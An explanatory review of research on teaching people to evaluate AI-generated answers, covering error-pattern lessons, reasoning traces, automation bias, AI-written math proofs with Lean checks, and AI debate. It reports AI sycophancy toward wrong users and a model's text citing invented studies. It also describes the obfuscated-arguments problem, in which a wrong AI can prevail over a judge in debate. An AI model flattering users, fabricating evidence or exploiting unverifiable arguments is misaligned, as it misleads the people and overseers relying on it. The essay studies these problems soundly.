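It isn't clear that training made people better at telling good requests from bad ones. The agents succeeded less often with trained people in all three situations, including when they collected for Save the Children, a real charity. Fan and colleagues note that among people who paid, the trained group gave more to charity than the untrained group ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). The difference may reflect better judgment, but the tutorial may also have changed who paid, so the two groups of payers may not be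 comparable.

Lessons can also try to change what people ask the AI. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness for survival, discussed their ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it.

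All participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group of 28 then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while a second group of 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of a prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. The second group's lesson did not significantly improve the accuracy of their final rankings or reduce the share of their wrong choices that the AI repeated (p = .712).

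The AI did become less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26). Koyuturk and colleagues call this an improvement in the advice, but it evidently wasn't enough to make the users' decisions better. The group taught about sycophancy also started with an AI whose ordering of wrong items was closer to their own, so part of the later drop could be a return to normal. With 60 people and only two tasks after the lesson, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

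*Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a semester-long study, with no control group, of 20 graduate students in research methods courses who used a chatbot as a questioning partner. The instructions required students to state and defend a position first. The chatbot was then supposed to reply only with questions and to present itself as a statistical system rather than an authority.

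Among the 18 students with complete surveys, average self-rated AI literacy rose from 204 to 229. This average gain was 0.94 times the spread of the individual gains, a measure that isn't comparable with the 0.58 for the role-playing tutorial. In one course, 11 students also rated their ability to evaluate AI-generated code or explanations before and after. Their average rating rose from 1.64 to 2.36 out of 3, but nobody tested their actual ability.

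Those 11 students also answered three factual questions about the course, and their scores didn't change significantly. Zahra and colleagues conclude that self-reports improved but demonstrated performance didn't. Their warning about self-reports is sound, but the contrast is less clear than they suggest. The share of correct answers rose on two of the questions and couldn't rise on the third, which every student had answered correctly before the course. The surveys of critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking, which were also self-reports, showed no significant change.

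A course like this might fall short because it relies on dialogue, which some students skip. In the chat transcripts, students ignored the chatbot's questions about a quarter of the time, often because they were pasting in the instructor's next question.

### Teaching where a particular model fails

Someone who knows that a model often gets unit conversions wrong has a more useful warning than someone who knows only that it makes mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues developed a way to find such patterns and teach them in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). It works as follows:

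1. A program represents each test question as a list of numbers, so that similar questions have similar lists. It then looks for clusters of questions where the model and people perform differently.
2. A language model describes what the questions in a cluster have in common. It refines the description by looking at similar questions outside the cluster.
3. The description becomes advice, such as not to use the AI for linear equations with one unknown.
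4. People learn the advice and practise applying it.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, report that teaching people about a model's errors helped them classify images with an image-recognition model. It did not help them answer exam questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from anatomy to marketing.

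Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason. The model's errors might have been too scattered to form patterns, the descriptions might have been inaccurate, or accuracy might have been the wrong measure of success. To decide whether a group of questions is worth a lesson, they use two quantities:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

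Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On unit conversions, it gets 60 wrong and 30 right. Advice not to use the model for unit conversions would have a coverage of 60/200, or 30%, and an error ratio of 60/30, or 2. Advice never to use the model would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 200/800, or 0.25, because it would also rule out the 800 right answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means that at least one in three of the answers ruled out must be wrong, but they say that a lower value could matter in medicine.

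A reader could catch some of this model's errors without looking at its reasoning. Someone who always rejected its answers about unit conversions would catch 30% of its errors and reject just under 4% of its right answers, for a d′ of about 1.26.

The researchers found worthwhile patterns in the models' errors, though a better model may have fewer of them. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo reached an error ratio of 0.5 in five curriculum topics, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o reached that ratio in one topic, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A lesson about GPT-4o would be easier to remember but would cover a much smaller share of the model's mistakes, and any such lesson goes out of date when the model changes.

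Part of the problem may have been that the descriptions people learned were too vague to apply. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a description matched a known pattern, Mozannar's method averaged at most 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important, according to Stringham and colleagues. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored as high as 4.47.

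To test the choice of measure, they taught 20 people the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. Participants saw 20 MMLU questions before and after the lesson and said whether they would use the AI, without having to answer the questions themselves. Eighteen of the 20 made better choices after the lesson, with an effect size of 0.88 (p = .0009).

That is encouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. Participants saw the same questions twice, so some might have chosen better the second time even without a lesson. The study recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because online workers in a pilot had often misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. Judging by the p-value, the 0.88, like the 0.94 for the semester course, is based on the spread of individual gains.

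People also applied some of the advice to questions it didn't fit. The share of correct choices rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The lesson had mentioned nearly all the subjects where choices improved. Where choices got worse, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly fit. There were so few questions across so many subjects that many of these figures must be based on a single question.

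People can learn to predict a model's errors without answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 60% of one type of four-option question correctly. Its error ratio is 0.67, high enough to justify a lesson by the standard above. But a person who knows nothing about the subject and avoids the AI will guess, and get 25% right. Good advice about when to doubt the AI helps only if the person has something better to turn to, such as a textbook or enough knowledge to check the answer. This may explain the disappointing result with GPT-3.5-turbo, but Stringham and colleagues can't confirm that because they didn't measure how accurately people answered with the AI's help.

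Their two quantities could also help readers decide which steps to check. If a model gets unit conversions wrong far more often than other steps, readers should check the conversions first, provided the conclusion depends on them. Neither group of researchers tried to teach this.

### Teaching people to judge reasoning

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, tested a 30-minute lecture on logical argument. Their 129 university students then read two unlabelled texts in Chinese about how family education affects children's critical thinking. An AI system from the Chinese company Baidu wrote one, and a student wrote the other. The researchers considered the AI's text clearly organised but short of real evidence, partly because it cited invented studies. They considered the student's text vivid but poorly reasoned.

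| Average rating for logical argument (out of 5) | After the lecture (80 students) | No lecture (49 students) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's text | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| Student's text | 3.78 | 4.20 |

The lecture group rated the student's text significantly lower than the other group did, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but the two groups rated the AI's text almost the same. Cun and colleagues say that the lecture group's reasons were more about the texts' logic, while the other group wrote more about language and personal feelings. If the student's text was badly argued, the lecture may have helped people see past its style.

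The researchers assigned whole classes, not individuals, so the groups also differed in other ways. Everyone who heard the lecture was an undergraduate in a writing class, while everyone who didn't was taking a master's course in creative thinking. Students also gave each text a single rating and did not have to find a mistake. A rating of 3.46 doesn't show whether someone noticed the invented studies, and some of those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence. A lecture on logic gives people little help in catching invented studies, because an argument from an invented study can be perfectly logical, and they would need to look the study up to discover the problem.

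### The missing trial

We know of no trial in which people were taught to find the steps on which an AI's conclusion depends and then compared with a control group on new AI reasoning. None of the 18 studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues appears to be such a trial, although the reviewers weren't looking for courses of this kind. The trial would not be especially difficult to run.

Researchers would randomly assign individual adults to one of two courses of equal length. One would teach argument mapping, including unstated premises and the denial test, with feedback on practice examples. The other would teach how language models work and what mistakes they make. Both groups would know that AI answers can be wrong, so a difference between them would be less likely to result from one group being more suspicious of AI. The same teachers should give both courses, and none of them should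 have designed either one.

The test would use 24 AI-written replies that nobody had seen in class. In one, the AI might say that a 6 kg turkey needs 35 minutes per kilogram in the oven, so if it goes in at 9:00 it will come out at 12:30, in time for lunch at 1:00 (the figures are invented). Six replies would be sound throughout, and another six would be sound except for a harmless error, such as the wrong century for the turkey's arrival in Europe.

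The other 12 would reach false conclusions, four for each of three reasons:

- *A false fact.* The recipe actually says 45 minutes per kilogram, so the turkey won't come out until 1:30.
- *A wrong calculation.* The turkey weighs 8 kg and needs 280 minutes, but the reply says 210.
- *An omission.* The recipe says to rest the meat for 45 minutes before carving, which the reply doesn't mention, so lunch will be at 1:15 at the earliest.

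Half the replies should be about everyday matters and half about a subject few people know, such as beekeeping. A short quiz at the start would identify anyone who already knew the subject. Each reply would come with a folder of documents, such as a recipe, containing the facts needed to check it. Before opening the folder, people would mark the steps on which the conclusion depends and write down any premise the conclusion needs but the reply leaves out. They would then check whatever they liked, accept or reject the conclusion, and name the step or missing premise behind any rejection.

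The researchers would need an answer key that lists the steps on which each reply's conclusion depends. To make it, two specialists could separately apply the denial test to every step. The researchers should drop any reply on which the specialists disagreed. Graders who didn't know which course a person had taken would judge the written answers about missing premises.

Everyone would take one test a week after the course and another six months later, each with a different set of AI answers. The researchers should randomize which set each person sees first, so that high scores on an easier second set aren't mistaken for lasting learning. They shouldn't remind people of the method before the second test, because people reading AI answers outside the study won't get a reminder.

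As in the trial of instruction and payment, about 350 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the researchers should start with about 440 in case a fifth drop out before the second test. Each of the two groups would make about 700 judgments of replies with omissions, which should be enough to detect an increase in the share caught from 40% to about 50%, even if one person's answers are somewhat similar. The test could therefore compare the courses, but individual scores would be too uncertain to certify a reader. For example, someone who caught 60% of the flawed replies and rejected 20% of the sound ones would have a d′ of about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.55.

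The researchers should report results for each kind of reply separately. If the trained group caught more wrong calculations but no more omissions, the lessons on unstated premises would have failed, whatever the overall score. If the trained group marked the right steps in the beekeeping replies but judged the conclusions no better than the other group did, even with the documents in front of them, they would have learned which steps to check without learning how to check them.

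## Can readers verify a technical step in a field they do not know?

Someone who has never kept bees may see which steps an argument about bees depends on and still have no way to judge them. Most people are in this position with most technical answers. What they can do depends on the kind of mistake a step might contain.

### What a newcomer can check

Suppose someone wants to run a heater in the garage from an extension reel, and an AI system replies (the figures are invented):

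1. The heater uses 2,300 watts.
2. The mains supply is 230 volts, so the heater draws 10 amps.
3. The reel can carry 13 amps, so it is safe to use.

A reader who knows nothing about electricity can use the denial test to see that the conclusion depends on the reel's limit, since a limit of 8 amps would overturn it. The reader can also do the division in a few seconds on a calculator, easily look up the voltage, and read the other two figures on the labels.

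The reader can also test a rule on a simple case. Suppose the reply added that two 13-amp reels joined end to end can carry 26 amps. By the same rule, ten reels could carry 130 amps through the same thin wire, and a reader with no training can find that suspicious.

A reader does need some training to notice that the cable has to be unwound. A cable wound tightly on its reel can't shed heat, so it may overheat at a current it would carry safely when stretched out. Twardy's rules for finding missing premises wouldn't reveal this premise, because nothing in the reply mentions heat or winding. An electrician would also know that dividing watts by volts gives the current for a heater but not for a compressor as it starts, when its motor briefly draws several times its running current. Some false rules also pass every simple test a beginner would think of.

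The missing premise about the cable is much harder to think of than to check. Many reels have a label that gives a lower maximum load for when the cable is wound, and anyone can read it. A newcomer may therefore be more likely to find the premise by looking up when a 13-amp reel can't carry 13 amps than by rereading the reply.

People with technical training can also miss a premise of this kind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim depended on the premise that a problem marked "open" on a website about Erdős's problems was unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing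 papers that he had missed. Readers could see the mistake without knowing advanced mathematics, but they needed to know how Bloom had compiled his list.

### Judging answers to problems they could not solve

The study of false trust by Palod and colleagues comes closest to measuring how people judge an argument that is beyond them. The participants were high-school graduates who had learned some science but could rarely solve the problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer from DeepSeek-R1 was right, and half the answers were wrong. The table shows the results for all five groups.

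| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The paper's own tables disagree slightly, so the last column can differ by about a percentage point from what the other two imply.)

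In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and of right answers by far more. In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", saying they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That description doesn't match the results for traces, and it fits those for the one-sided argument only a little better.

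The significance tests don't support the claim about traces either. Palod and colleagues compared the group that saw arguments for and against with each of the other groups, but did not compare the group that saw the trace with the group that saw only the answer. The group that saw both sides judged more answers correctly than the answer-only group (p = .032), but did not differ significantly from the trace group (p = .933).

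Even the advantage over no explanation is uncertain. A simple comparison of the two percentages, which the paper also reports, gives a range of −2.6 to 17.0 points for the difference, which includes zero. The p-value of .032 comes from a regression with a narrower margin of error than we would expect from about 190 judgments per group. In the same regression, one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided ones did (p = .017), but the range from the simple comparison again includes zero.

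Before seeing each answer, people said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they couldn't, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with the two-sided arguments and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who thought they might solve it given more time, accuracy was highest with the two-sided arguments (64.0%, compared with 61.7% for the trace). These groups are too small to rank the two formats. Both probably help a little, but people still misjudged about two in five answers with either one.

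People were worse at judging an AI's answer when they said the trace had helped them see how the AI reached it. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

One of the exam problems shows how a reader can sometimes avoid having to check the method. The problem was to find the area under the curve x² cos x/(1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. The argument against it was that the solution might misapply a symmetry rule or get the sign of one term wrong, which would turn the −2 into +2. A reader who can't do calculus can't tell whether the solution contains either mistake.

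Anyone with a calculator can try a few values of x and see that the curve stays below 0.55. The range is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than about 1.7. The other three options on the exam paper come to about 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7. If one of the four options is right, a reader who knows only that the question is about an area can pick it.

### How much expertise helps

Subject knowledge only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

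In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI in the study of radiologists was simulated and that 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion in every case, so the results also don't show how well they would have done without one.

A smaller study did compare readings with and without AI, and experience seemed to matter more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 23.3% with them, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. But with only 30 ratings at each level of experience, the study may have been too small to detect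 an effect on experts.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An expert who has already seen the AI's answer may therefore add less than a reader hopes, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Proofs that few people can follow

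Mathematics is the hardest case, because only a few specialists may be able to check a step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

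Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. Most people who have done school algebra know what a sign error is, but they could find this one only by following the algebra around it.

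It isn't clear who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody has yet checked enough of the proofs to say how many contain errors.

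Even experts can't follow some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The same article reports that ChatGPT, when asked, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", but a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether that objection is sound either.

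Understanding a proof can take far longer than producing one. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting one proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. If each of the 372 groups of results took two specialists that long, the total would be 7,440 person-days, or more than 30 working years for one person. The real total could be very different, since some results will be much easier than this one and some much harder.

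Bañuelos also reports that amateurs have used a method devised by the mathematician Youness Lamzouri to get results they don't understand from AI models. Someone who receives such a result can't rely on the sender to explain a doubtful step.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Someone writes the claim and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A sign error in the proof would normally make the check fail. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

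The kernel can check hundreds of steps that no lay reader could follow, but some things remain for a person to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an explanation on a company's website, lists three:

1. *Added assumptions.* The code can declare new axioms, which Lean then takes as true without proof.
2. *Skipped steps.* The word "sorry" tells Lean to accept a claim for now without a proof, and everything built on that claim then passes too.
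3. *The statement itself.* The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the claim in the paper's title.

A patient newcomer could manage the first two. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and the reader can compare them with the three that Lean's main library normally uses.

The third needs someone who knows the subject. Lean would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is a perfect square. The statement is true, but only because no prime number is divisible by 4. In a research paper, the conditions that rule out every case might be hidden in several definitions. Familiar symbols can also mislead. With the numbers Lean uses for counting, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula can look right to a mathematician but mean something different in the code.

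A proof can also pass the check without matching the paper published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen later showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The answer may well be right, but the Lean check doesn't help a reader who is unsure about a line in the paper, because the computer checked a different argument.

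Mathematicians therefore still have work to do after the computer has finished. In late October OpenAI released a claimed disproof, with a Lean version, of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any computer program can solve certain puzzles. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists will examine it, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo and Paturi are especially well placed to say whether the hypothesis in the Lean code is the one they meant.

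### Why a few spot checks don't settle a long argument

When an argument is long, a natural response is to check a few steps and trust the rest. This works badly if the conclusion needs all of them. Suppose an argument has *n* necessary steps, each with an independent probability *r* of being true, and the reader verifies *k* of them. Then:

probability that every step is true = *r*^(*n* − *k*)

If an argument has 40 independent steps that are each 99% reliable, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. Verifying five raises it only to 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70. To get above 0.95, the reader would have to verify 35. If exactly one step is false, a random check of five has a 12.5% chance of including it.

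The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A single misreading may cause several mistakes, as the sign error did. If errors tend to occur together, the argument is more likely to have none, and the probability of that can be as high as 0.99. It can't fall below 0.60 however the errors are related, because 40 steps with a 1% chance of error each have at most a 40% chance of containing one. The conclusion can also be true even if a step is false. OpenAI repaired some of its flawed proofs and kept the results.

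A reader learns more from spot checks about how reliable the steps are in general. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the steps are 99% reliable or only 90% reliable. At 90%, all 40 steps would hold just 1.5% of the time. If five random steps are true, the chance that the steps are 99% reliable rises from 50% to about 62%, and the chance that the whole argument holds rises from about 34% to 44%. That is a bigger improvement than before, but the argument is still more likely to fail than to hold.

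It matters a great deal which steps a reader checks. Suppose an argument depends on 40 steps, of which 35 are routine and 99.9% reliable, and five are difficult and only 90% reliable. The argument has a 57% chance of holding, and verifying the five difficult steps raises that to about 97%. An expert can often tell which five they are, but a newcomer usually can't, and may instead check the steps that look complicated, which in mathematics are often the routine ones.

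### When nobody can name the false step

People can sometimes be certain that an argument contains a false step and still be unable to find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in their 2020 work on debate between AI systems.

In an example of our own, an AI system claims that a particular 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into 1,000 ranges. For each range, it gives one line of argument stating that no number in that range divides the 600-digit number exactly. If every line is true, the number is prime.

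The conclusion is quick to test because dividing 2^(N − 1) by any odd prime N leaves a remainder of 1. If N is 15, for instance, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. The test shows this without revealing the factors 3 and 5. A computer can run it on a 600-digit number almost instantly. If the remainder isn't 1, at least one of the 1,000 lines is false, but identifying which one would require finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of that size.

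Debate between AI systems doesn't solve the problem of verifying a step in an unfamiliar field, because the critic can't say which half of the argument contains the mistake. If only one line of a thousand-line argument is false, any line the critic picks has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who insists on seeing the false line will side with the system that is wrong.

Readers shouldn't insist on finding the faulty step before they doubt a conclusion. If a family's neighbours have an identical house and paid more for heating after they bought the same heat pump, the family has a good reason to doubt a calculation that promises savings, even if they can't find anything wrong with it. A course that gives credit only for naming the faulty step would teach people to ignore evidence like this. The evidence does have to bear on whether the conclusion is true, since otherwise readers could reject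 any long argument they disliked without finding a fault in it.

Readers are worse off when they have no quick test. Someone who saw only the 1,000 lines would find each plausible and have no reason to suspect that one was false.

### When to stop reading

We suggest the following rule, which nobody has tested. For each unchecked step that the conclusion depends on, the reader asks what they would find if the step were false, and where they would look. If they have an answer, they look. When they have no answer for any of the remaining steps, they stop reading and get help from an expert or a formal check. Rereading the argument may make it feel more familiar, but it won't make those steps more likely to be true.

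Asking the AI system to break a step into smaller ones sometimes helps, since a newcomer may be able to check some of them. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes how the company asked its model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs, written for a set of research problems, so that people could verify them more easily. But OpenAI did this after experts had given feedback, and a newcomer might not know which parts to ask about.

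Like any other check, an expert's help is worth paying for when it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, and the risks from several unchecked steps add up. Suppose an AI system designs a drain for a wet lawn, and the plan depends on four claims about soil that the homeowner can't judge (the figures here are invented). If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 8%. Replacing a failed drain would cost £5,000, so the expected loss is up to £400, and a £150 visit from a drainage engineer is worth it if the engineer would catch the error.

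The homeowner doesn't know that the figure is 2%, but they can work out that the visit is worth paying for if each claim has more than about a 0.75% chance of being wrong. It is easier to decide whether the AI is wrong more often than that than to estimate its exact error rate.

A formal check is useful only when someone can state the claim exactly, as in mathematics or software, and someone who knows the subject can read the statement. For most other questions, the reader needs to ask an expert. It is better to ask the engineer how to drain the lawn, and whether anything about the soil could cause trouble, before showing them the AI's plan. The mammography results suggest that even very experienced people struggle to ignore a wrong suggestion once they have seen it.

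Researchers could test the rule by giving people AI answers from fields they don't know and paying them for each correct decision to accept or reject an answer. People could spend part of that money on an expert's opinion. In half the answers, people could check the important steps with a calculator or a reference page, while in the other half they would need subject knowledge. Each half would include both sound and flawed answers. One group would learn the rule, and another would spend the same time practising careful reading.

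If the rule works, people who learned it should buy expert opinions mainly for answers they can't check themselves, and should earn more than the other group after paying for those opinions. If they buy more opinions about everything, the lesson has only made them less confident. The researchers should also vary whether the expert sees the AI's answer before giving an opinion, to measure how much this affects the expert's judgment.
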